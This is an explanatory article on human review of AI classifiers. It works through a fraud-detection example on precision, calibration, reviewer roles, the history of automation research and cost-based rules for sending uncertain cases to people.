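# Human-in-the-loop review of AI classification

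## What it means to keep a person in the loop of a classifier

A classifier is a computer system that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories. It may label a scan "normal" or "abnormal", a message "spam" or "not spam", or a benefit claim "ordinary" or "suspect". Hospitals, online platforms and public agencies use classifiers because their staff cannot examine every case. All classifiers make mistakes, so organizations often give a person a defined part in producing, checking or correcting the results. Engineers and lawyers call this person a "human in the loop".

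Keeping a person in the loop can mean several different arrangements, which catch different mistakes. Telling them apart takes a little arithmetic, because a reviewer's usefulness depends on what kinds of mistake the classifier makes and which cases the reviewer sees.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means stronger evidence that the case belongs to the category the operator is looking for. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier assigns that category to every case that scores at or above it. The category assigned to a case is called the classifier's prediction, even when it concerns an existing fact, such as whether a claim is fraudulent. A prediction that a case belongs to the category of interest is called a flag.

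Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its classifier flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. The figures are invented, but any search for something rare produces a similar pattern.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Honest | 490 (false positives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
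| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, which here is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which here is 180 out of 670, or about 27%. Nearly three out of four flagged files that a caseworker opens will therefore belong to honest claimants.

That result surprises people who know only the 90% and 5% rates. It follows from prevalence, the share of all cases that truly belong to the category, which is 2% here. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of the honest claims produces more flags than catching 90% of the fraudulent ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, the same classifier would flag 900 claims correctly and 450 wrongly, for a precision of 67%. An agency cannot assume that a precision figure from one population will hold in another.

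Overall accuracy is even less informative. The classifier gets 9,490 claims right, or 94.9%, while a rule that flagged nothing would get 98% right and catch no fraud.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A lower threshold would catch some of the 20 missed frauds but also flag more honest claimants. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law-review article on how regulators use human involvement, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make the same point about skin photographs. A setting that catches more cancers will typically also mark more benign lesions as cancerous. They add that the two errors often differ in seriousness, so the choice of threshold is partly a judgement about who should bear the mistakes.

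Calibration is a separate property, and it matters most when the reviewer can see the score. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are fraudulent. The average score of the claims flagged by a calibrated classifier equals its precision, which is 0.27 in the example. If the agency's screens show 0.8 or 0.9 beside most flags, the scores overstate the risk, and a caseworker who reads them as probabilities will suspect far too many people. The classifier could still rank claims well from less to more suspicious.

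### Three jobs under one name

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines "human in the loop" to include people who provide feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. It traces the phrase to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. For classifiers, it is useful to separate three jobs.

One way to keep a person in the loop is to have them help train the classifier. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal of human involvement as an accurate model at minimum cost. Developers select examples that the model cannot yet recognise, people label them, and the model learns from the new labels. Some of the gains in the survey were substantial for their time. In 2020 work on outlier detection by Chai and colleagues, for example, recall rose from 88% to 94%. But labelling past claims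 for training gives a person no say over how the classifier handles a new claim.

Another job is deciding individual cases. A caseworker opens a flagged claim, looks at the evidence, and confirms the flag or removes it. Anyone who checks a prediction and has the power to change it is a reviewer, and a decision that differs from the prediction is an override. Most of the research on whether people catch a machine's errors concerns this job.

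The remaining job is to monitor a system in use by watching error rates and complaints, and to move the threshold, order retraining or switch the system off when needed. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from correcting individual outputs, using the example of a tool that scores head scans for signs of bleeding. A radiologist who corrects the output for one patient does what they call real-time oversight. Someone who watches whether the tool gradually gets worse over many patients, and eventually has it retrained, does systemic oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the label "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance, an arrangement that can handle large volumes but is slow to reveal harm to individuals.

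An agency can fill only one of these posts and still truthfully claim to have a human in the loop. A typical definition requires only "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", which *Humanwashing* (2026) dismisses as practically meaningless. The criticism is fair, because that definition would include a labelling contractor who finished work two years ago.

### In the loop and on the loop

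Human roles in deciding cases can be divided further by what happens when the person does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe a human in the loop as a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. They compare a human on the loop to a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can stop or change it.

If the agency stops a payment only after a caseworker signs the order, the caseworker is a gate. If payments stop automatically five days after a flag unless the caseworker cancels the order, the caseworker is a switch. When the caseworker is ill for two weeks, a gate produces a backlog, while a switch lets all 490 wrong flags take effect. A gate also causes harm if the agency withholds money while a flag awaits review, because the delay then affects mostly honest claimants.

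At level 5 of an older scale of automation, the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that the scale presents this change as one more step towards autonomy, when the person now has a different kind of role.

Baum and Laux also make a more contentious claim, that genuine oversight is always an on-the-loop role. They argue that someone who must approve every output is a working part of the process, and that if the approval is routine, that person oversees nothing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* instead ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest form, though also the slowest and liable to decay into rubber-stamping under heavy volume. Both positions recognize the risk that an approver will approve everything. Baum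 and Laux argue on conceptual grounds and offer no measurements, so they do not establish that a person who can veto outputs catches more errors than one who must approve them. That depends on how often the person in either role would notice a wrong prediction and act on it.

The meaning of "human in the loop" varies enough that readers have to check each author's definition. Crootof and colleagues define it as anyone who takes part in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. This includes people whom others would describe as "on the loop", as well as people who are of no use in the role. They chose this definition because the laws they examine regularly put people into automated processes without ensuring that they can do the job.

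The answer also depends on which tasks one counts as part of the loop. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, which has no human in the loop if its task is to move up and down on request, since lift operators have gone, but has every passenger in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. The same ambiguity arises at the benefits agency. If a caseworker must sign off each flag and the agency pays all other claims automatically, a person is in the loop for 670 decisions but not for the other 9,330.

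### Review before the decision, audit after it

A perfect caseworker reviewing the 670 flags would clear all 490 honest claimants and confirm all 180 frauds, raising precision from 27% to 100%. Recall would stay at 90%, because she would never see the 20 frauds that the classifier missed. Reviewing flags can only remove them, so it can lower recall but not raise it. If a caseworker wrongly cleared one in ten of the flagged frauds, she would miss 18 of the 180, and recall would drop to 81%.

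To find any of the 20, someone has to open unflagged claims, of which only about one in 467 is fraudulent. Reading all of them would defeat the purpose of the classifier. Instead, the agency can draw an audit sample, a set of cases selected by a stated rule, and have people check it to estimate how often the system errs. The rarer the errors are, the larger the sample needs to be.

Review protects an individual claimant from a wrong flag before it does harm, while an audit protects the agency and its future claimants from an unknown error rate. In Baum and Laux's terms, a periodic audit acts on the system's later behaviour and cannot alter the decision at hand. If an audit in December shows that precision was 27%, an honest claimant who lost a payment in March benefits only if the agency also reopens old cases.

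If the agency holds back a week's decisions until someone has reviewed them, Baum and Laux still count that as intervention in the decisions themselves, because the reviewer can act before the decisions take effect. The length of the delay does not determine which of the two kinds of arrangement it is.

The share of flags that reviewers overturn gives the agency a rough estimate of precision, but not of recall. The table includes the 20 missed frauds only because the example stipulates them; a real agency that never opened an unflagged claim would not know whether it had missed 20 or 2,000. Even the estimate of precision assumes that the reviewers are right. Counting errors requires a reference label, the category treated as correct, and a hurried caseworker's verdict may be a poor one.

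Complaint handling falls between review and audit. Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that in online content moderation, two European Union laws bring in qualified staff only after the initial decision, which an automated system may have made. Like reviewers, these staff reconsider single cases, but the decision may already have had its effect. Complaints also come overwhelmingly from people harmed by a wrong flag, since people whose fraudulent claims were accepted don't report the mistake.

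### What the person is there for

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons to involve a person and find that policymakers rarely state which ones they have in mind. The most obvious reason is to catch errors.

As a cautionary case about correction, Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, the system Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to identify fraud. It sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor. When people did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Drawing on an Associated Press report, Crootof and colleagues give an error rate of 93% for these automatic findings and 44% for findings in which a human reviewer took part, which means precision was 7% and 56% respectively. The two rates cover different sets of cases, so the difference between them does not cleanly measure what the reviewers contributed.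 However, the 44% error rate shows that a process with a human reviewer can still accuse many innocent people.

Correction can also mean fitting a general prediction to an individual. An estimate of a treatment's risk may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Regulators may also want the reviewer to counteract a bias the classifier learned from its data.

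A person may be in the loop to give reasons. Someone who learns why an agency stopped a payment can decide whether to accept the decision or contest it. But a reviewer who doesn't know how the classifier reached its prediction can only rationalise it. Crootof and colleagues also cite research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although how the decision-maker had gathered the data mattered far more.

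Another purpose is to have someone bear responsibility, and this is the purpose most open to abuse. It is fair to hold reviewers responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to decide. Without those, the reviewer becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", taking the blame that belongs to the people who designed or bought the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways such arrangements fail and similarly concludes that many of the failures are outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat. For instance, a caseworker who sees only flagged cases cannot fairly be held responsible for the 20 frauds that the classifier missed.

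Another reason to keep a human in the loop is respect for the person the decision concerns. Some argue that having a machine judge an important matter treats that person as an object, and that having a human decide is itself a mark of respect. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a weaker version may be more palatable, in which the value comes from what the human does, such as listening to the claimant's account or considering circumstances missing from the data.

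The other roles on their list are to take over when the system fails, slow it down, show that somebody has done something about automation, preserve jobs, and help users deal with the system.

A reviewer needs different powers for each of these purposes. To correct errors, a reviewer must be able to change the outcome. To give honest reasons, the reviewer must understand the prediction but doesn't have to be able to change it. A reviewer who is there to absorb blame may only need to be present. Crootof and colleagues accept that a regulator may want a person involved for the sake of other values even where accuracy suffers. A study that finds reviewers adding errors is therefore a strong reason not to use them for correction, but a much weaker reason not to give a claimant somebody to talk to.

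## Where the idea came from in automation research and human-computer interaction

Psychologists and engineers were debating which tasks to leave to people long before public agencies had classifiers. Human review of a classifier's output, such as a caseworker checking a fraud flag, draws on two lines of that work. One dealt with control rooms and cockpits, where an operator monitored automatic equipment and was responsible for the result. The other dealt with office software and design tools, where a user corrected a program designed to help them.

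### What people and machines each do better

The best-known early attempt to divide work between people and machines concerned air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) was a research plan for the United States' Air Navigation Development Board. It included a comparison of people with the machines of the day, which became known as the Fitts list.

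| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
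| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues described some of these statements as little better than informed opinion, and they correctly warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build. Their example of human pattern perception was a driver who recognises his own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust. Classifiers for scans or photographs also recognise categories under changing conditions, so people no longer have such a clear advantage in perception, though judgement is still the usual reason for adding a reviewer.

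In the same report, Fitts and colleagues considered four arrangements, from full automation to human control with better displays and computers. They thought automatic control with a person monitoring it was among the worst, which is an inconvenient finding for anyone designing a review step. People with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. A monitor who has to take over in an emergency also needs to know what the traffic was doing just beforehand. They added that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill at manual control.

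They therefore proposed that machines should monitor people, rather than the reverse. For example, equipment should prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, expected readers to dispute this and wrote in the foreword that research could settle it. The report conceded that people already monitored electrical substations and might do some monitoring jobs better than machines.

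Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped for a closer partnership between people and computers. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information, plotting graphs and putting other people's figures into comparable form. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the record suggested to him that computers should do the clerical work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

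Licklider also expected people to handle situations so unlikely that no programmer had provided for them. He pointed out that each such situation is negligible by itself, but together they are often too common to ignore. If a benefits agency meets 100 kinds of odd claim, and each kind turns up once in 10,000 claims, about one claim in 100 is odd. This is still a good argument for sending unusual cases to a person, if somebody can recognise them as unusual.

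Licklider distinguished his proposed partnership between people and computers from "semi-automatic" systems, which began as fully automatic projects and fell short. Their operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Someone who spends the day clearing a classifier's wrong flags is more like those operators than like the scientist Licklider had in mind.

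Neither Fitts nor Licklider specified who acts if the person does nothing. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank did so in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their scale of automation has ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to tell anyone. Baum and Laux criticise this scale, and their gate and switch correspond to its level 5 (approval) and level 6 (veto). The scale describes only authority, so a person at level 5 may have full power to refuse without being able to tell when they should.

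### Where the "loop" came from

The loop in "human in the loop" is a control loop. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. A pilot holding a course does much the same with eyes and hands, so engineers could treat the pilot as one component of the loop. A United States Air Force report based on a chapter by Fitts discussed "man as a link in a control system" in relation to servo engineering, the design of devices that correct their own errors.

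The phrase "man-in-the-loop" was in use in aviation research by 1981, when Ephrath and Young published "Monitoring vs. man-in-the-loop detection of aircraft control failures". The title contrasts two roles: the person in the loop flies the aircraft, while the monitor watches an automatic system fly it. By that distinction, many people whom organizations now describe as "in the loop" of a classifier are monitors.

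Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that performance in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) took this to suggest that computer aid is most useful when the workload is high. She was much more doubtful about asking people to stand by and watch.

### Bainbridge's argument

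Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants and also used examples from flight decks. Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The designer cannot automate everything, so the operator does the rest, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

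Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching the system, an experienced operator may control the plant no better than an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

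Operators' knowledge also fades when they stop running a plant by hand. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it, but someone who only monitors a plant has to act in an emergency without that knowledge.

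Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source where little happened. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes another consequence, that an unskilled supervisor would not know what to look at or look for.

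Bainbridge's most radical claim is that the human monitor has "an impossible task". The owner installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, working faster, taking more into account and applying more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge asked why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree if it was too poor to make the decision in the first place.

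The claim applies only partly to classifiers. It is strongest where the reviewer sees the same data as the classifier and has only a few seconds to review them. A caseworker who can phone the claimant or obtain a document the classifier never had is doing a different task, and may well be right when the classifier is wrong. The argument about vigilance also depends on how rare errors are. When nearly three out of four flags are wrong, a caseworker sees errors all day and is unlikely to forget what they look like. A more precise classifier would make the job more like the one Bainbridge described, with long runs of correct predictions and an occasional mistake.

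She considered several remedies and found a difficulty in most of them:

- Operators can run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies.
- Designers can have the computer decide by a method and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if a different method would be more efficient.
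- Adding artificial failures would keep operators alert, but it would also teach them to distrust the system.
- Computer advice can add work. In a 1980 study by Ephrath, performance was worse with the computer's help because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Classifiers generally do not fail obviously, because a wrong prediction has the same form as a right one.

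Bainbridge thought the Fitts list was no longer sufficient, because giving each task to whichever of the person or machine does it better ignores how the person's remaining tasks fit together and how the person stays competent at them. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Her paper is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, and it contains no measurements of people reviewing classifications. It did identify most of the problems studied in later experiments on automation bias and raised in present-day concerns about lost skill.

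### Agents, direct manipulation and LookOut

Designers of office software faced a milder version of the problem in the 1990s. Some researchers favoured interface agents, programs that watch the user and act on their behalf. Others wanted better tools for direct manipulation, in which the user clicks and drags visible objects. In 1997, Pattie Maes, who favoured agents, and Ben Shneiderman, who favoured direct manipulation, published a debate between them. An agent saves effort if it correctly predicts what the user wants, but wastes effort if it is wrong. Direct manipulation avoids these errors but leaves the user with all the work.

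Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed combining automated assistance with direct control by the user. In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the program can take the next step. Horvitz demonstrated the idea with LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that helped people schedule meetings.

When a user opened a message, LookOut's text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's team first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user whether to go ahead, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct.

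LookOut chose the option with the best expected result. Each option had one value if the user wanted help and another if the user did not, and the program weighted the two by their probabilities. Asking was less of a nuisance than an unwanted action, but slightly worse than doing what the user wanted without asking. This produced two thresholds for the probability that the user wanted help. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one.

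The thresholds could change with the circumstances. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the probability required for action should rise. It should fall when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. Users could state how much they valued each outcome or set the two thresholds themselves.

Horvitz listed twelve principles, several of which assume that the program will often be wrong. Users should be able to start or dismiss the service easily and refine its results, and poor guesses should cause them little trouble. When a guess is uncertain, the program should do less but do it correctly. If LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week. It also recorded which messages the user scheduled meetings from, and kept learning from those records.

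LookOut's middle band is an early form of deferral, in which a classifier settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Horvitz gave no error rates for the classifier and did not compare people working with and without it, so his paper supports the logic of the design but does not demonstrate its benefits. Unlike most review steps, LookOut had the advantage of asking people about their own intentions, so the user's answer was the reference label. A caseworker who receives a doubtful claim from an agency's classifier, for example, may not know the right answer.

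### Users who build and correct classifiers

Other researchers wanted users to shape the classifier itself, which users have little chance to do in ordinary machine learning. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) describe a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for biochemists. At each meeting the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small, and the specialists adjusted the settings afterwards. Interactive machine learning lets subject experts make such corrections themselves and see the effect immediately.

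In *Interactive machine learning*, Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) had people build classifiers without a learning algorithm. The user chose two attributes, saw the cases on a scatter plot, and drew a polygon around a group to split it from the rest. Further splits produced a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a category. Ware explains in the software's documentation, *userClassifier*, that users could also let another classifier take over at any point in the tree.

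Even non-experts in the subject often built good classifiers this way. They did well when a few attributes were enough to predict the category, while the algorithms did better when many attributes mattered in combination. The journal version, *Interactive machine learning* (2001), adds an artificial example in which knowledge of the subject let a user build a far more accurate model than the algorithms could. Ware and colleagues named a "symbiosis" of user and algorithm, Licklider's word, as the next challenge.

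Fails and Olsen built Crayons, described in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003), for designers who wanted a camera to follow a hand or a laser spot but knew nothing about image processing. To make a hand tracker, the designer created two "crayons", one for skin and one for background, and painted a few pixels of each on a photograph. Crayons trained a classifier on those pixels and showed how it classified every pixel in the picture. In the paper's example, the first classifier labelled too much of the hand as background. After the designer painted over some of the missed skin, the next one labelled too much of the background as skin. Another correction largely fixed this.

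The cycle had to be fast to work. Fails and Olsen required the program to retrain in one to three seconds, although a designer's brushstrokes could produce around 100,000 labelled pixels and the program calculated about 175 features for each. They wanted a designer to finish in minutes, whereas adjusting a hand-made classifier could take weeks or months. Crayons had to reflect what the designer wanted, whereas the usual aim of machine learning is to predict correctly on new data. If Crayons failed on a new picture, the designer could paint again. A second paper, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), presented the cycle as a general model of training, viewing and correcting.

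Most people who tried Crayons said they concentrated on the parts of the image it had classified wrongly. They could spot these errors by looking, because anyone can see where a hand ends. But a caseworker reviewing a list of suspected frauds has to investigate a claim before knowing whether it was classified wrongly.

In 2014, drawing on user studies of how people want to teach a system, Amershi and colleagues warned that users are "people, not oracles". In machine learning, an oracle is a source that supplies the right label whenever the program requests one. A method called active learning relies on an oracle. The program requests labels for the examples expected to improve it most, often those it classifies with the least confidence, and so usually needs fewer labels. But when Cakmak and colleagues had people teach a robot this way, the constant questions annoyed them, and some said they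 lost track of what they were teaching. When the robot asked questions only some of the time, it learned just as fast and people liked it better.

People also wanted to give more than labels. Stumpf and colleagues showed participants paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and invited them to correct its mistakes in any way they liked. The roughly 500 responses included suggestions to add new features and change the weight of existing ones. Kulesza and colleagues later let users ask a text classifier why it had chosen a category and then adjust its reasons. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but all of them ran into difficulties, such as choosing which of thousands of words to adjust. Kapoor and colleagues gave novices a table of correct and incorrect predictions in which they could ask for fewer errors of one type in exchange for more of another.

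A review queue that presents one flag after another, with buttons to confirm or clear each, resembles the stream of questions that Cakmak's participants disliked. However, Amershi and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the user's role, not to survey the field fully. They also note that active learning had worked well in applications where people were paid to label over long periods, so salaried reviewers may tolerate a queue that volunteers would abandon. The studies still suggest that such a queue fails to collect much of what a reviewer could contribute, including the reason for an override.

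### From steering a tool to answering for its output

LookOut and Crayons put a person in the loop to make a tool more useful to that person. The user decided what the tool was for, could recognise a good result on sight, could change the tool's behaviour, and could close it if it didn't help. If it made mistakes, the user was the one inconvenienced.

Policy added the human reviewer to protect other people, such as benefits claimants. In the benefits agency, managers choose the threshold and developers train the classifier. The caseworker checks the flags, and her override may change one claim without the developers ever learning of it. If she misses an error, an honest claimant loses money, and she may have to answer for a decision she did little to shape. Her position is much closer to that of Bainbridge's plant operator than to that of a designer training a classifier with the Crayons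 tool. A legal requirement for human review can put a person in that position, but it does not make the errors visible or give the person time to look for them.

Restoring reviewers' ability to steer the classifier would help only up to a point. Crayons was meant to adopt its user's view of what counted as skin, and no one else had a stake in the answer. A fraud classifier should not adopt one caseworker's view of what counts as suspicious, because retraining it that freely would change how the agency treats claimants whose files she has never opened.

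## Deciding which predictions a person checks

A caseworker can correct a wrong prediction only if she sees the claim. The agency can send her every claim, only the flagged ones, or only those the classifier is uncertain about. It can also train a second model to estimate which claims she is more likely than the classifier to judge correctly. These rules differ in how much of her time they take and which mistakes they leave uncorrected.

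### Every claim, or only the flags

In the benefits example, the classifier flagged 180 of the 200 fraudulent claims and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. To compare routing rules, the agency has to assign a cost to each outcome. Suppose paying a fraudulent claim costs 100, wrongly stopping an honest one costs 20, and having a caseworker read a claim costs 2. The unit does not matter, because the comparison depends only on the ratios between these costs.

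The table shows the total cost with a caseworker who is always right and with one who misjudges 10% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest claims.

| Rule | Caseworker always right | Caseworker wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 11,800 | 11,800 |
| Review the 670 flags | 3,340 | 6,120 |
| Review all 10,000 claims | 20,000 | 41,600 |

A perfect caseworker who read every claim would find all 200 frauds, but the reading alone would cost more than the classifier's mistakes. The fallible caseworker makes things much worse, because she wrongly stops 980 honest claims, twice as many as the classifier. Even with a perfect caseworker, reading only the flagged claims is cheaper unless a missed fraud costs more than 933. An overpaid benefit is rarely that serious, though a missed cancer might be.

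Reviewing only the flagged claims takes far less work, but it leaves 20 frauds undiscovered. The rule is also crude, because the caseworker reads near-certain flags as well as doubtful ones and never sees a claim that scored just below the threshold.

### The cost of leaving a case unread

A better rule compares the effort of reading each claim with the harm of leaving it unread. The idea comes from early work on machines that recognise printed characters. Chow (1957) let such a machine reject a character instead of naming it, which engineers call the reject option, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings.

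*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-category version of Chow's rule. An error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, and the machine rejects a case when the probability that it is positive lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it rejects cases with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues add in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that a rejection must cost less than 0.5, since guessing at random between two categories costs 0.5 on average.

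In the benefits example the two errors have different costs, so the limits are no longer symmetrical. Let p be the calibrated probability that a claim is fraudulent, and assume for now that the caseworker is never wrong. The agency has three options:

- If it pays the claim unread, it makes a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of 100p.
- If it stops the claim unread, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of 20(1 − p).
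- If it sends the claim for review, it pays 2.

Reviewing a claim is cheaper than paying it unread when 2 < 100p, which means p > 0.02. Reviewing is cheaper than stopping the claim unread when 2 < 20(1 − p), which means p < 0.90. The agency should therefore review claims with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.90, pay those below that range and stop those above it. If it had no reviewers, it would pay claims with probabilities below one in six, where 100p equals 20(1 − p), and stop those above.

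The lower limit is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed case. The upper limit is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a wrong flag. If an agency assigned a cost of 2 to a review and 100 to both a missed fraud and a wrongly stopped payment, it would review claims with a predicted fraud probability of up to 0.98. Above that limit, payments are stopped without anyone reading the file, so the cost assigned to a wrongly stopped payment determines how many claimants lose money this way.

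Horvitz's scheduling assistant LookOut used two thresholds in much the same way. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a retrospective simulation in which only moderate-risk mammograms went to a radiologist.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the caseworker clears 10% of the fraudulent claims she reads and stops 10% of the honest ones. A review now costs 2 for her time, plus 0.1 × 100 × p for frauds she clears, plus 0.1 × 20 × (1 − p) for honest claims she stops:

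2 + 10p + 2(1 − p) = 4 + 8p

Review is cheaper than paying unread when 4 + 8p < 100p, which simplifies to 4 < 92p, or p above about 0.04. It is cheaper than stopping unread when 4 + 8p < 20 − 20p, which simplifies to 28p < 16, or p below about 0.57. The caseworker's errors therefore narrow the band where review is cheapest from 0.02–0.90 to 0.04–0.57.

| Probability of fraud | Pay unread | Stop unread | Perfect review | Review with 10% errors |
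|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 19.8 | 2 | 4.1 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 19.4 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 0.70 | 70 | 6 | 2 | 9.6 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 1 | 2 | 11.6 |

At a probability of 0.70, a perfect caseworker is worth consulting but the fallible one is not, because the honest claimants she saves would not make up for the real frauds she clears. If her error rate rose above about 44%, no claim would be worth sending to her. An agency that does not know its reviewers' error rate cannot work out which claims to send them. It may also have more claims in the band than its staff can read.

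### When the score misleads

The derivation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, but they do not have to be accurate everywhere. With a perfect caseworker, an error that turns 0.6 into 0.4 changes nothing, because the agency reviews the claim either way. Errors near the limits matter more. If 30% of the claims scored at 0.95 are honest, stopping every claim with that score without review costs an average of 6 per claim, three times the cost of a review.

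Classifiers estimate their probabilities from data, so the probabilities normally contain some error. Hendrickx and colleagues advise against applying Chow's rule directly to estimated scores. They prefer Tortorella's method, which sets the cutoffs from the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates in tests. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for each category.

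A single pair of limits is also suitable only if the scores are equally reliable for all kinds of case. If a classifier's scores are accurate for employees but too high for self-employed people, the agency will stop too many self-employed claimants without anyone reading their cases. It can recalibrate the scores for each group or set separate limits, but Hendrickx and colleagues point out that setting several limits takes more data than setting one.

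Confident errors are harder to deal with. Even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, about ten in every thousand claims it scores at 0.01 are fraudulent, and the agency pays all thousand without review. Under the cost rule, the agency accepts those losses because finding the ten fraudulent claims would cost more than paying them. This reasoning doesn't apply when the classifier gives a confident score to a kind of claim that wasn't in its training data.

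Hendrickx and colleagues therefore distinguish two reasons for rejecting a case. In ambiguity rejection, the case falls where the classifier cannot separate the categories, for instance because fraudulent and honest claims look alike in the available data. More training data will not help if the deciding fact is missing from the file. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data, and its score may be high, low or in between. A separate filter can measure how far each new case is from the training cases and send the distant ones to a person, whatever their scores. This would help with the odd situations Licklider wanted people to handle, but not with a fraudster who copies an ordinary honest claim, because the copied claim is neither ambiguous nor novel.

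Scores can also become wrong after the agency has checked them. Suppose fraud rises from 2% of claims to 10%, while fraudulent and honest claims each look the same as before. The odds of fraud rise from 1:49 to 1:9, a factor of about 5.4, and the odds for each claim rise by the same factor. A claim the classifier still scores at 0.01 now has a probability of about 0.05. Paying it unread costs about 5 on average, but the rule doesn't send it to the caseworker. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) warn in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, that a model's performance can decline this way without any obvious system failure. Processor and memory use, which technicians normally monitor, don't change.

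### Learning where the person is stronger

The cost rule used the same error rate for the caseworker on every claim, but she may be very good at checking housing costs and poor at reading business accounts. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to hand a case to a person, based on how well each is likely to do.

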